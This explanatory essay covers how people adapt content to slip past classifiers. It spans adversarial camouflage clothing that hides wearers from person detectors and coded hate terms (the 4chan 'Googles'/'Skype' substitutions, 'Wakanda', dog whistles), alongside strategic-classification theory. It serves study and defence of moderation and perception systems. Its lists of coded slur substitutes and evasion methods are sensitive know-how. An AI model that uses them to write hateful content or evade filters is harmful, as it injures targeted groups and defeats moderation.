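# Adversarial adaptation to category boundaries in content moderation and machine perception

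## What a category specification is and how its boundary can be attacked

A classifier is a computer program that sorts things into categories people have defined. The camera software of a driverless car sorts shapes on the road into pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The moderation software of a social network sorts posts into those that may stay up and those that break a rule. An adaptation is a change someone deliberately makes to a thing so that a classifier will label it differently. Adaptations are common among people who post forbidden material and very rare among people crossing a road, though they are technically possible in both cases.

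In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) made clothing with a computed camouflage pattern that hides the wearer from person detectors, the programs that find people in images. It worked in real scenes, at various distances and angles. The idea is several years old. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) traces it from a single image patch to patches on T-shirts and then to cloth patterned all over, which works from every side. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) describes one outfit that beat several defences against such attacks.

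On 22 September 2016, a thread on the message board 4chan called for "Operation Google", according to *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016). Google had announced machine-learning tools against trolling, and the thread proposed replacing racial terms with company names. *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media* (Magu, Joshi and Luo, 2017) describes Twitter users writing "Googles" for Black Americans and "Bings" for Asian people in hateful posts. A filter that matches slurs would miss these substitutes.

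These look like the same trick. Whether they are depends on what somebody wrote down before any program ran.

### Labels, missed cases and false alarms

A classifier outputs a label, such as "pedestrian" or "not hateful". Most classifiers compute a score and apply the label when the score passes a threshold that the operator has chosen. A missed case belongs to the category but does not get the label, while a false alarm gets the label without belonging to the category. Lowering the threshold reduces missed cases but increases false alarms. Engineers track this tradeoff using recall, the share of real cases that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct.

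When a category is rare, even a low false-positive rate can make most flags wrong. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from a single day in 2022, and estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful. At that rate, 100,000 tweets would include 290 hateful ones. A classifier that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise 261 correct alarms and about 997 false ones, so roughly four in five alarms would be wrong.

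Real classifiers had the same problem. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any of the eight languages, and GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model since superseded, reached high recall only with very low precision. Most of the false positives were profane or aggressive posts that attacked no protected group. The scores were still useful for ranking posts for human review, since about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2%. Evasion adds to these errors, and a moderation system that misses a coded post was probably already missing many uncoded ones.

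### What a specification contains

A category specification is a written statement of what belongs to a category. It also describes the boundary cases and sets the performance required of a classifier. Counting a classifier's errors requires a standard for what belongs, which the specification provides. The category boundary is the line between what the specification includes and what it excludes.

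One such public document is the sheet that annotators used to label *Mixed Signals* (2025), a dataset of laser scans for driving research. The sheet has columns for what each category includes and excludes, a rule that a pedestrian with a stroller gets one box for both, and headings for edge cases and version history. One table has annotators leave unclear objects unlabelled, but another has them use an "unsure" category. The sheet also groups mopeds with Segways, while the published definitions group them with motorcycles.

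The performance requirement depends on the labelling rules. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives the example of a system that must place every pedestrian within 50 centimetres of the true position. Because a person takes up more space than a single point, the figure means little until the labellers know which part of the body to mark. The guidance suggests the part closest to the roadway.

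Words alone do not fully specify a category. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) explains that no complete formal definition of a pedestrian exists because it would rest on further concepts, which nobody can specify for an array of pixels either. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that the labelled examples must count as part of the specification.

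Older text moderation classifiers learn from labelled examples and need retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a model that takes the written policy as an input each time it runs, so loose wording in the policy can now directly cause classification errors.

### Two definitions side by side

*Mixed Signals* defines pedestrians as "Individuals traveling on foot", walking or running. This doesn't cover a cyclist waiting at a red light. For that case, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) report in *Ambiguous Annotations* a widely adopted rule that anyone with at least one foot on the ground is a pedestrian. A plausible combined definition is that a pedestrian is a person walking, running or standing, including one who pushes a bicycle or sits on one with a foot on the ground, while a person with both feet on the vehicle is a rider.

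Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which governs Facebook, Instagram and Threads, prohibits "direct attacks against people — rather than concepts or institutions" based on protected characteristics. These include race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religious affiliation, sexual orientation and sex.

The pedestrian definition depends on the terms "person" and "on foot", and a labeller with a sharp enough picture can settle both by looking. The person's clothing and intentions are irrelevant. Meta's definition depends on "attacks", "people" and "on the basis of", none of which is visible on the screen, so the labeller has to decide what the post means, whom it targets and why. The same insult breaks the rule if it is aimed at someone for being Muslim but not if it is aimed at someone for parking badly. The speaker's purpose also matters, since Meta allows people to quote a slur in order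 to condemn it, or to use one about themselves, if the intention is clear.

*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) identifies 14 building blocks in 20 definitions of hate speech. Nearly every definition includes four of them: a form of communication, a target, problematic content, and the attribute for which the target is attacked. The attribute separates hate speech from mere offensiveness. An optional block states that hate can be implicit or coded. The researchers gave three fairly small language models definitions of varying detail. More detail helped particularly with implicit hate, but the overall effect varied by model.

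The boundary of a category is partly a choice. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* protects veterans and treats age as a protected attribute in its own right, while Meta does not list veterans and protects age only in combination with another characteristic. *HatePRISM* (2025) finds no agreed definition of hate speech among legislators, platforms and researchers. Definitions of pedestrians also vary. The labelling company Scale AI puts people on scooters and skateboards under a pedestrian label, but the foot-on-the-ground rule would often make them riders.

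### Classifier error and gap in the definition

The person in the printed clothes meets the pedestrian definition because they are a person on foot, and the definition has no clause about clothing. Any human who looked at the scene would say so at once. The wrong label is therefore a classifier error, and the engineers need a better detector but can leave the definition as it is.

If a platform's rule is a blocklist, a list of expressions that it removes or flags whenever they match, and "Googles" is not on the list, a program that applies the list flawlessly will leave up a post from Operation Google that uses the word. The program is correct under the rule as written. This is a gap in the definition, where the written rule no longer clearly covers the changed thing but the rule's purpose still does. Better matching cannot help, so somebody has to change the rule. Adding the new word helps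 only for a while. *Using LLMs to discover emerging coded antisemitic hate-speech in extremist social media* (2024) warns that fixed glossaries of coded terms quickly go out of date, and *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024) found "Wakanda", the fictional country of the *Black Panther* films, used in place of a racial slur.

Under Meta's wording, the same post is a violation, because someone who writes about "Googles" what they would otherwise have written about Black people is attacking people on the basis of race. The policy also covers words often used as proxies for a protected characteristic. If Meta's software misses the post, that is a classifier error, as with the shirt. Whether the substitution exploits a gap in the rule or a classifier error therefore depends on how the rule is worded.

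A rough way to tell a program's error from a gap in the specification is to show a well-informed person the specification and the changed thing. If the person says the specification covers it, the program made an error. If the person hesitates, or has to say no despite seeing that the rule was meant for exactly this case, the specification has a gap. The person's knowledge matters more for speech than for roads. Recognizing a person in a loud shirt takes no special knowledge, but understanding the code word "Googles" takes common ground, the shared knowledge that lets an audience decode a speaker's message. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) observes that code words, unlike altered spellings, keep nothing of the original word's appearance, so readers depend on context and shared interpretation. A moderator without that knowledge will mark the post harmless, and if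 the post goes into a training set, the wrong label will be treated as correct.

Rules that prohibit attacks have gaps too. Meta also removes posts that merely describe people with slurs, which it defines as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation", often because of their history. A post might say only that some "Googles" have moved in next door, using the word in place of an established slur. The slur itself would be enough to break the rule. But a newly coined substitute has no history of oppression, and nothing else in the sentence is an attack, so two careful reviewers could both read the policy correctly and still disagree about the post.

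A speaker can also exploit a gap in a definition without using coded language. *Hate Speech* (Barnes, 2022), an encyclopedia entry on the philosophy of the subject, compares "Arabs out of France" with "Only French Nationals should occupy France", which is milder but says roughly the same thing. If a definition covers the first sentence because it creates a hostile environment, it is unclear whether it should also cover the second, which many readers will find odious and many will not. A more accurate classifier can't resolve this, because there is no correct label until someone decides whether the definition covers the second sentence.

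Car engineers draw nearly the same distinction. The ISO standard *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) separates "insufficiencies of specification" from "performance insufficiencies". It covers situations the designer did not anticipate, but excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use.

### Change and doubt without an evader

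Inputs can drift away from a category specification without anyone trying to evade it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety argument for an experimental emergency brake that runs in a simulator. Its data specification lists the pedestrians the system should expect: men and women in casual or business-casual clothes, boys in jeans and a sweatshirt, and male road workers. The list came from the simulator's catalogue of figures. It already omits a girl in a raincoat, and a new fashion in coats would leave out more people, even though they weren't trying to avoid detection. Language drifts in the same way. Drift and evasion can be hard to tell apart in the error statistics, since both show up as unfamiliar inputs and falling accuracy. The difference appears after the system is repaired, because evaders change their behaviour in response to the repair, while fashion changes for unrelated reasons.

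Other cases are unclear even though nothing has changed. The foot-on-the-ground rule is simple, but in many street images the foot is not visible. Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules will cover every case, and that longer instructions cause new errors because annotators cannot remember them all. They measure ambiguity by asking several annotators whether an object is a human being. If *p* is the share of "yes" among the definite answers and *u* is the share of annotators who cannot tell, the ambiguity is 1 − (1 − *u*) × |2*p* − 1|. It is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the definite answers split evenly or nobody can tell. Eight "yes" and two "no" answers give 0.4.

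Using estimated answers for a large pedestrian dataset, the team discarded training examples with an ambiguity score of 0.65 or more. The retrained detector raised fewer false alarms but had slightly lower recall. It did worse on heavily occluded pedestrians because they were overrepresented among the discarded examples. Ambiguous labels therefore push a detector towards false alarms even without an adversary.

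Sometimes a category is dropped because it has too few examples. *nuScenes* (2020), another driving dataset, removed classes with fewer than 10,000 annotations from its detection task. That task has no classes for wheelchairs, strollers or personal mobility devices, although the dataset labels them. This omission was not a response to people trying to evade detection.

*Lost in Moderation* (2025) lists harmless homonyms of slurs, reclaimed slurs and dialects such as African American English among the things that moderation software mistakes for hate speech. Reclaimed slurs are the hardest of these to label because, as *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) stresses, members of the group concerned do not all feel the same way about them. The right label is in doubt even when a person uses one among friends and disguises nothing.

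### Words for disguised speech

A coded term is a word, number, emoji or spelling that carries a hidden meaning for readers who know it. The watermelon emoji, which stands for the Palestinian flag, is a familiar example.

A dog whistle has an innocent meaning for most people and a second, often hateful, meaning for an in-group. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean "worldly" and a few take to mean "Jewish". The innocent meaning gives speakers deniability because they can claim it when challenged. "Googles" is a coded term but a poor dog whistle, because a sentence about Googles moving in next door has no innocent reading.

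A euphemism such as "passed away" hides nothing. Everybody knows what it means, and it is there to spare feelings.

Algospeak is wording altered so that people understand it but automated moderation misses it, whether or not the content is harmful. The standard example is "unalive", for "kill" or "dead". People use such words to talk about grief and offer support, but also to get around rules that exist for good reason. Algospeak overlaps with euphemism and symbolism, and which label fits can depend on how a term is used. The watermelon, a symbol of solidarity with Palestinians, becomes algospeak when someone posts it to get past a filter, while "unalive" is a euphemism when someone says it in face-to-face conversation, where there is no filter.

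## Why some targets adapt and others do not

Someone who writes "unalive" instead of "dead" to get past a filter accepts a clumsier word so that the post stays up. Strategic classification is the theory of classifiers whose subjects make this kind of trade, accepting some drawback to change their features and get a better label. Most work in the field builds on the model in *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might use the number of books to pick its students. Parents who heard about this could fill an attic with unread books, and the number would stop predicting how well children do.

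### The order of moves

The game has two players. On a social network, they are the platform and a person who wants to post. The platform moves first and publishes a classifier *f*, which gives every possible post either +1 (it stays up) or −1 (it comes down). The person has a post with features *x*, looks at *f*, and presents *y* instead, choosing the *y* that maximizes

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*),

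where *c*(*x*, *y*) is the cost of turning *x* into *y*. Moving from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so the person adapts only if the cheapest acceptable version costs less than 2. Otherwise they leave the post as it is.

The platform wants *f*(*y*) to match the true label of the original *x*. The model is therefore built on the assumption that an adaptation changes how a post looks but not its true label. This assumption is reasonable when a writer swaps a slur for a company name, but poor when the writer deletes the insult, because the post has then actually improved.

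People change what they post once a platform publishes a moderation rule, so a classifier trained on last year's posts gives the platform the best rule for posts that people will stop sending. The platform does better if it predicts which posts people would send in response to each possible rule, then picks the rule that makes the fewest errors on those posts. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds to that move.

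Hardt and colleagues do not think that keeping the rule secret is a robust alternative. Rules leak, and outsiders can work them out by watching which posts survive. Secrecy can also increase prediction error. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the difference in prediction error between a hidden classifier and a published one, when the designer has allowed for gaming in both. It gives a condition under which this price is positive, which makes publishing the better policy. A designer who hides the rule has to predict how people will respond to their own guesses about it, which is harder than predicting how they will respond to the rule itself.

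### A worked example

Suppose a platform scores posts from 0 to 1 and removes those that score 0.6 or more. Before anyone adapts, every post that scores 0.6 or more breaks the rules, and no post below 0.6 does. Keeping a post up is worth 10 to its writer. Each 0.1 the writer takes off the score reduces that value by 3, through awkward wording or lost readers.

A post at 0.8 has to drop by 0.2, which costs 6. That is less than 10, so the writer adapts and the post stays up. A post at 0.95 has to drop by 0.35, which would cost 10.5, so its writer does nothing and the platform removes it. No writer will lower a post by more than about 0.33, so every violating post between 0.6 and about 0.93 stays up, and the filter catches only those above that range.

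The platform can anticipate this by lowering the threshold to about 0.27, where getting a post that starts at 0.6 under it takes more effort than the writer can spend. All the violating posts then come down. But an innocent post at 0.4 is also above the threshold, and its writer must spend 4 units of effort to keep it up. The writer of a post at 0.59 must spend nearly 10. If all these writers do so, the platform makes no errors, but only because innocent people did the extra work.

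### Easy and hard costs

The cost in this example is separable, which means that it has the form

*c*(*x*, *y*) = max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}.

Here *c*₂(*y*) is the cost of ending up at *y*, and *c*₁(*x*) is the credit for what the person already has. A family with 50 books that wants 100 pays for the other 50. For separable costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that a fast algorithm can get as close as the designer likes to the best possible accuracy, however complicated the true category is. If two versions of a post cost the same to reach, accepting only one achieves nothing, because people will move to that one. So the designer may as well rank all posts by cost and accept those above a cutoff. The algorithm then only has to find the cutoff, which it does by counting errors on labelled examples.

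The problem is much harder with general costs. Even when the cost behaves like an ordinary distance, getting very close to the best accuracy is NP-hard, which means no efficient algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This remains true if the designer knows the correct label of every post. In an intermediate case, a person has *k* separable ways to change and uses the one with the lowest cost, but the running time of the known algorithm grows exponentially with *k*. Speech is probably closer to the hard case, since a writer can misspell a word, replace it with an emoji, use a code or put the text in a picture.

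The researchers also tried the method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They rated each possible change by how much it would hurt the spammer's business. Deleting a link defeats the purpose of the message, while adding a few words does almost no harm. Once they simulated even a little gaming, their classifier beat a standard one, although they had deliberately given it somewhat inaccurate ratings.

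Disguising a hateful post similarly risks hiding its meaning from the intended readers, though the risk is smaller when they share the writer's background knowledge. A writer who uses "Googles" loses very little of the message among people who followed the 4chan thread, but almost all of it among other readers.

### Who pays for a stricter threshold

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2019) defines the social burden as the average minimum cost that people who deserve the good label must bear to get it. The paper proves that any gain in accuracy over the rule that ignores gaming also raises the social burden. The proof assumes that the cost rises steadily as people make themselves look more deserving, and that looking less deserving is free.

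In the invented example, suppose innocent posts are spread evenly from 0 to 0.6. A threshold of 0.6 puts no burden on their writers, while a threshold of 0.27 puts an average burden of about 2.8 on them. A threshold of 0.45 lets through violating posts that start below about 0.78, but it reduces the average burden to about 0.6. Most earlier research had looked at the two extremes, and Milli and colleagues argue that designers should usually choose something in between. One of their cases is an aid agency after a disaster, which can't afford to help everyone who games its criteria but also shouldn't make desperate people work to prove their need.

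The burden of adapting also falls unevenly. Deserving members of one group may start further from acceptance, or may find each step harder. In both cases a stricter threshold widens the gap between groups, though the first case requires a further mild condition on the burden of changing. If the same change is κ times as burdensome for one group as for another and the groups are otherwise alike, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden of the better-off group. In an illustration using 301,536 American credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so raising the lending threshold added more to their burden. The calculation assumes a burden per point, since nobody observed what borrowers did. On a platform, people are most exposed if their harmless posts already score high, as when they speak a dialect that the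 filter misclassifies.

### Targets that lose by being missed

The models discussed so far assume that everyone wants the same label. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues, 2021) instead gives each subject a number *r*, which can be positive, zero or negative, for how much they prefer the label +1. The subject chooses *y* to maximize *r* − *c*(*x*, *y*) if *y* is labeled +1 and −*c*(*x*, *y*) otherwise. The paper's example is Covid testing early in the pandemic, when people with paid leave wanted to qualify for a test, while some low-income workers without leave preferred not to, because a positive result could cost them their wages.

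If +1 means "no pedestrian here", *r* is hugely negative for someone crossing a road, because the car may not brake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that going undetected is worth −10,000 and a coat with an adversarial pattern costs 50. Wearing the coat gives −10,050 and doing nothing gives 0, so the best response is to change nothing. Even if the coat were free, wearing it would give −10,000.

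This is the main reason the two cases differ. When evasion gets easier, more hateful posts get past the filter. In the example above, if the effort needed to lower a post's score by 0.1 fell from 3 to 2, every violating post would escape the original threshold. But a pedestrian has no reason to wear a patterned coat in front of a car, however cheap or easy to make such coats become.

Pedestrians sometimes change how they look to drivers, but they do so to be seen, for example by putting a reflective vest over dark clothes at night. *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives* (Levanon and Rosenfeld, 2022) studies subjects who, like the designer, want the correct label. Its examples are services such as recommendation systems and search engines, but the same reasoning applies to the vest. When incentives align, the subjects' changes can make the classifier more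 accurate, and the designer should explain openly how it works. A carmaker therefore has good reason to tell people what its cameras see best, whereas a platform that publishes its blocklist also tells evaders which words to avoid.

The value of going undetected depends on the camera as well as the person. A coat that hides its wearer from detection software may be worth its price in front of a security camera, but it is worthless in front of a car. The person who benefits from an error may also be separate from the object being classified. For example, someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign may want cars to misread it. Sundaram and colleagues treat such attacks as the special case in which every input "prefers" the wrong label. If a given change is equally difficult whoever makes it, then in this special case an algorithm can find the best linear classifier for a set of training examples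 in polynomial time, but the problem is NP-hard when preferences are mixed.

### Moderation as a game

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, apply the theory to social media directly. In their model a user wants to say *x*, but a harmful trend, such as election misinformation, rewards posts that lean in a direction *e*. The user publishes *z*. If the filter lets *z* through, the user gains according to how far *z* points along *e*, and in any case pays *c* times the squared distance between *z* and *x*. With no filter, the user would move to *x* + *e*/(2*c*), so people who find it cheap to bend their words bend them further. With a filter, there are three possibilities:

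- If the post that the user would ideally publish is allowed, they publish it.
- If it is not allowed but the original *x* is, they stop at the nearest permitted point on the boundary.
- If *x* itself is over the line, they either accept removal or move to the boundary, whichever pays better.

For instance, a user at 0 whose *c* is 1, facing a trend of strength 1, would like to move to 0.5. A filter that blocks everything above 0.3 makes them stop at 0.3, so the squared distance between their post and what they meant to say is 0.09 instead of 0.25. The researchers call this distance social distortion and count it only for users whose original post was acceptable. A filter reduces distortion most when its boundary runs through the densest part of the content, where it influences many users. But a boundary there also removes many posts, and one at the edge protects free speech best. Finding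 the best linear filter under a cap on removals is NP-hard, so the researchers use an approximation. On synthetic data it produced the expected tradeoff: as they put more weight on free speech, more content stayed up, and the reduction in distortion first rose and then fell.

The model accounts well for people who tone down a post to stay within the rules, but less well for coded language. The researchers assume that the platform already knows the harmful trend, and they treat a user's move from the forbidden side to the boundary as beneficial. A writer who replaces a slur with a code word makes the same move, as measured by the filter, but the post is as hateful as before.

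### People who do not calculate

The theory assumes that subjects find the best response, but real people often don't. In a user study in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024), 100 Americans had ten hours to divide between the parts of a college application, and a chart showed them the exact weight of each part. With two equally weighted parts, 21 of 27 people found the best split, but with four unequally weighted parts, only 1 of 24 did. People tended to put too little into the most important part. The paper also proves that poor responses can hurt the designer, because deserving people may fall short.

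Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, build such biases into the game using prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses. People feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, judge their chances from a rough idea of where they stand, and overrate small probabilities. A designer who ignores these biases may over-defend, guarding against adaptations that nobody makes, or under-defend, planning for smaller adaptations than people actually make.

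The invented example illustrates over-defence. Lv and colleagues' default setting makes a loss weigh 2.25 times as much as a gain. Applying that multiplier to the writers' costs, with everything else unchanged, stops the writer of the post at 0.8 from adapting, because a cost of 6 feels like 13.5. A threshold of about 0.45 would then be enough to catch every violating post. A platform that assumes writers calculate perfectly will still lower its threshold to 0.27. At that threshold, an innocent writer at 0.5 faces a cost of 7 that feels like almost 16, does nothing, and loses the post.

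In simulations on spam data, the accuracy of a conventional strategic classifier fell from 83.9% to 78.4% when the simulated subjects became biased, while Lv and colleagues' classifier reached 89.3%. But the subjects had the kinds of bias that Lv and colleagues' classifier was designed to handle. The result is evidence that knowing people's biases is useful, but it does not show whether spammers have these particular biases.

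Committed evaders may calculate better than survey participants, who spent about five minutes on a task with nothing at stake. Evaders can try again and compare notes. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to trade tips on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Still, *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) describes how well the best-response model fits reality as an open question, and *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) lists evaluation on real humans as future work.

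### Unknown costs and unknown words

Designers also have to guess the costs. *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* (Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, 2023) proves that if the guess is wrong at all, a classifier that would be perfect under the assumed costs can, in the worst case, do no better than chance under the true ones. That worst case uses data constructed to cause trouble. The Apontador experiment suggests that a wrong guess can do less harm on ordinary data, but a designer can't be sure of that in advance. The paper recommends listing all the plausible costs and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result across them.

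A new word causes a deeper problem, because the theory assumes that the platform measures a fixed list of features and that people change only how they score on them. When 4chan users gave "Googles" a second meaning, they added something that no existing filter measured. In the invented example, the writer at 0.8 no longer has to lower the score gradually, at 3 per step. One substitution might take the post to 0.1 for a total of 2. Until somebody learns the new meaning, the platform could catch the post only by lowering the threshold to 0.1, which would also remove ordinary complaints about a search engine.

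In *New Terms, New Toxicity*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 974 Chinese terms that look harmless but have acquired a toxic use, such as "Android" for a person of low status. They then tested filters on 490 toxic sentences containing such terms. Google's Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, caught 5.9%, Baidu's moderation service caught none, and three other Chinese services caught between 17% and 26%. General-purpose language models did far better. Gemini-3-flash-preview, a Google model since superseded, caught 91.8%. A small model that the researchers trained to look up unfamiliar terms on the web caught 92.9%.

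So a classifier that can look things up doesn't have to wait for retraining. But the researchers counted a term as toxic only if ordinary web search results revealed the toxic meaning, so the public web had already explained every word in the test. A code that a small group agreed on yesterday has no such page, and it protects its users best at that stage. Many of the terms are also plain slang that may not have been coined to fool a filter.

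Even harmless new words can change a classifier's output. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 341 pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they used a recent coinage, such as "doomscrolling", or an older expression with the same meaning. Six models each labelled only one of the two sentences hateful in more than 10% of pairs. A model's rank on standard hate speech tests did not reliably predict its rank on this one. Most of the models were small or old by current standards, so the exact rates matter less than the standard tests' failure to reveal this weakness.

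### Who makes the change and who gains

The basic model assumes that the same person has the features, bears the burden of changing them and benefits from the new label. In practice, these can be different people, and the harm usually falls on someone else. The table includes number plates because drivers who dodge tolls and speed cameras have the clearest reason of any road users to adapt.

| What changes | Who makes the change | Who gains | Who is harmed |
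|---|---|---|---|
| A slur, replaced by a coded term | The writer | The writer and readers who know the code | The group under attack, and innocent writers if the platform tightens its filter |
| A stop sign with a patch | An outsider | The outsider, if anyone | People in the car and near the junction |
| Clothing with a patch | The wearer | The wearer, in front of a security camera; nobody, in front of a car | People whom the security camera protects; the wearer, in front of a car |
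| A number plate that a camera cannot read | The driver or owner | The driver, who avoids a toll or a fine | Drivers who pay, and people whom the speed limit protects |

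## How coded terms are coined, spread and found

A coded term has to be obscure enough that filters and outsiders miss it, yet familiar enough that its intended readers understand it. This balance shifts over the life of the term. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes an idealized life cycle in terms of sensitivity, the share of the intended audience that gets the hidden message, and specificity, the share of everyone else that does not.

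Suppose a writer has 100 intended readers and 900 outsiders. In the first week, 10 intended readers and no outsiders know the code, so its sensitivity is 10% and its specificity is 100%. A year later, 90 intended readers and 450 outsiders know it, so sensitivity has risen to 90% and specificity has fallen to 50%.

### Coinage and early use

Operation Google, the 4chan campaign of 2016, tried to skip the slow first stage by announcing a whole code at once. It used "Google" for Black people, "Yahoo" for Mexicans and "Skype" for Jews, the last because it sounds like an older slur. A summary in Digital Hate Review adds "Skittle", a sweet, for Muslims. A filter could not simply block these names because they were so common in innocent posts.

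For *Seeking optimal Human/Machine collaborative practice in antisemitic terminology detection*, Melillo, Emami and colleagues searched lightly moderated platforms for posts from January and February 2024 that contained any of 24 known antisemitic terms. "Skype" accounted for 45% of the 47,186 posts, more than any other term, but the great majority of these roughly 21,000 posts were about the calling app. The researchers concluded that the word's use as antisemitic code had quickly faded. However, they set the "Skype" posts aside after a short look, so some hateful uses may remain among them.

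Most coded terms start with less publicity. *Uncovering coded antisemitism online takes both human expertise and AI automation*, an article in The Conversation by members of the same university project, reports that new terms tend to come from a few influential people in antisemitic circles online. Their communities then adopt the term or drop it. "Cultural Marxism", which grew out of a belief that Jewish intellectuals want to subvert Western culture, became widely used. "Jew jab", from a conspiracy theory about Covid vaccines, soon disappeared.

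Coded terms can mark who belongs to a group as well as evade moderation. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right TikTok accounts that use emojis, numbers and symbols for both purposes. *Coded Hate*, from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, shows a video that pairs the slogan "Never Lose Your Smile" with the hashtag "#austrianpainter". The hashtag refers to Hitler, and people who recognize the reference get the small satisfaction of being insiders.

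Belonging also explains why new hateful terms keep appearing on 4chan, where users can post open slurs and have little moderation to evade. A term coined there for fun becomes an adaptation only when somebody uses it on a stricter platform to evade its filter.

### How one sentence carries two messages

The linguist Kimberly Witten counts a phrase as a dog whistle only if the speaker deliberately gives it a second meaning that most of the audience will not notice. *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation, and Philosophy of Language* (Saul, 2018) takes an example from George W. Bush's 2003 State of the Union speech, which credited the American people with "wonder-working power". Most listeners heard ordinary, uplifting political language, but fundamentalist Christians recognized a phrase they use for the power of Christ and could conclude that Bush was one of them.

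Saul calls this kind of dog whistle overt, because its target audience knows that it is getting a message. A covert dog whistle works on people who do not notice it. In 1988 the campaign of George H. W. Bush used an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had attacked a couple while on leave from prison. The advertisement showed his photograph but never mentioned race. Racially resentful voters were more likely to favour Bush the more they saw of it. That link began to weaken as soon as Jesse Jackson called the advertisement racist.

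Saul reports a survey experiment that found the same pattern with the words "inner city". When researchers asked people whether to spend money on prisons for violent criminals or on antipoverty programmes, their answers were unrelated to their racial attitudes. When the question said "violent inner city criminals", racial attitudes strongly influenced the answers.

Coded terms such as "1488", a neo-Nazi number, are overt in Saul's sense, since the people who use them know what they mean. A covert dog whistle loses its effect once listeners notice it. When a journalist or moderator exposes an overt one, its users have less deniability, but people who had never heard of the code also learn it, and some of them may take it up.

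People can also pass on a dog whistle unwittingly. The Horton advertisement ran briefly in a small area but became famous because television news replayed it in reports on crime and negative campaigning. Saul calls such repetitions amplifier dog whistles and argues that the amplifiers are not responsible for the original message. The repetitions can have the same effect on an audience as deliberate use, which is a problem for any rule that depends on what the speaker meant.

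Philosophers disagree about where a dog whistle's hidden message comes from. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on dog whistles, sets out the main positions. Jason Stanley holds that repeated association makes the hidden message part of a word's conventional meaning. Justin Khoo holds that the word only prompts listeners to draw conclusions from beliefs they already have. Robert Henderson and Elin McCready hold that the speaker signals a persona, or type of person, to listeners who can recognize it. In *dogwhistles. ideology and trust*, McCready (2020) distinguishes dog whistles that signal the speaker's persona from those that enrich the meaning of the sentence. McCready also argues, against Khoo and Saul, that a dog whistle needs some degree of convention.

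Saul argues, against Stanley, that a coded word carries its hidden message only in some contexts. Stanley holds that "welfare" always suggests that Black people are lazy. But a Black speaker can tell a left-wing Black audience that her mother was on welfare while she earned an engineering degree, and nobody would hear an insult. The experiments also found that such words lead people to apply their existing attitudes to a question but generally don't change those attitudes.

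The dispute matters in practice because somebody can write down a word and its hidden meaning if the meaning belongs to the word, but if listeners work the message out from what they already believe, a speaker can change every word and still convey the same message.

Some coded terms seem to get their meaning by agreement, and others from stereotypes that readers already know. "Skype" had no hateful meaning until a group agreed on one. *Substitution* (Risius, 2024) describes a post on X that claimed "the Chinese" control the American music industry and listed familiar conspiracy theories about Jews. Nobody had given "Chinese" a new meaning, but readers recognized the stereotypes, and one replied, "Exchange Chinese for Jewish?" A blocklist has no term to match in such a post, because the hateful content is in the accusations.

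The post had millions of views, and some of the people who replied had not recognized its coded meaning. One pointed out that the accompanying photograph showed a South Korean singer. Recommendation software that promotes posts with many replies counts a correction like any other reply, so this person helped spread the post. Risius concludes that ambiguity increases engagement. That is plausible, but the evidence is a handful of posts, and Risius does not compare them with similar posts that named Jews openly.

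### Why deniability helps a term travel

Fus-Holmedal (2025), in *Linguistic Plausible Deniability*, gives the example of a driver who has run a red light and asks the police officer whether they can "take care of the ticket on the spot". A corruptible officer hears an offer of a bribe. If the officer objects, the driver can claim to have meant paying the fine by card. If the driver had openly offered money to be let off, they could not claim an innocent meaning. Deniability comes in degrees, and the driver's excuse is not very good, but it only has to be hard to disprove.

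Anyone who repeats the message can use the same excuse. Many people would refuse to pass on a statement they recognized as racist, because they do not want to be racist or look racist. A deniable version gives them an innocent reading to rely on, and some never notice the racist one. Critics are also under pressure to assume the best interpretation. Fus-Holmedal argues that such messages therefore spread more efficiently and seem more acceptable, while granting that prejudice in the audience also contributes.

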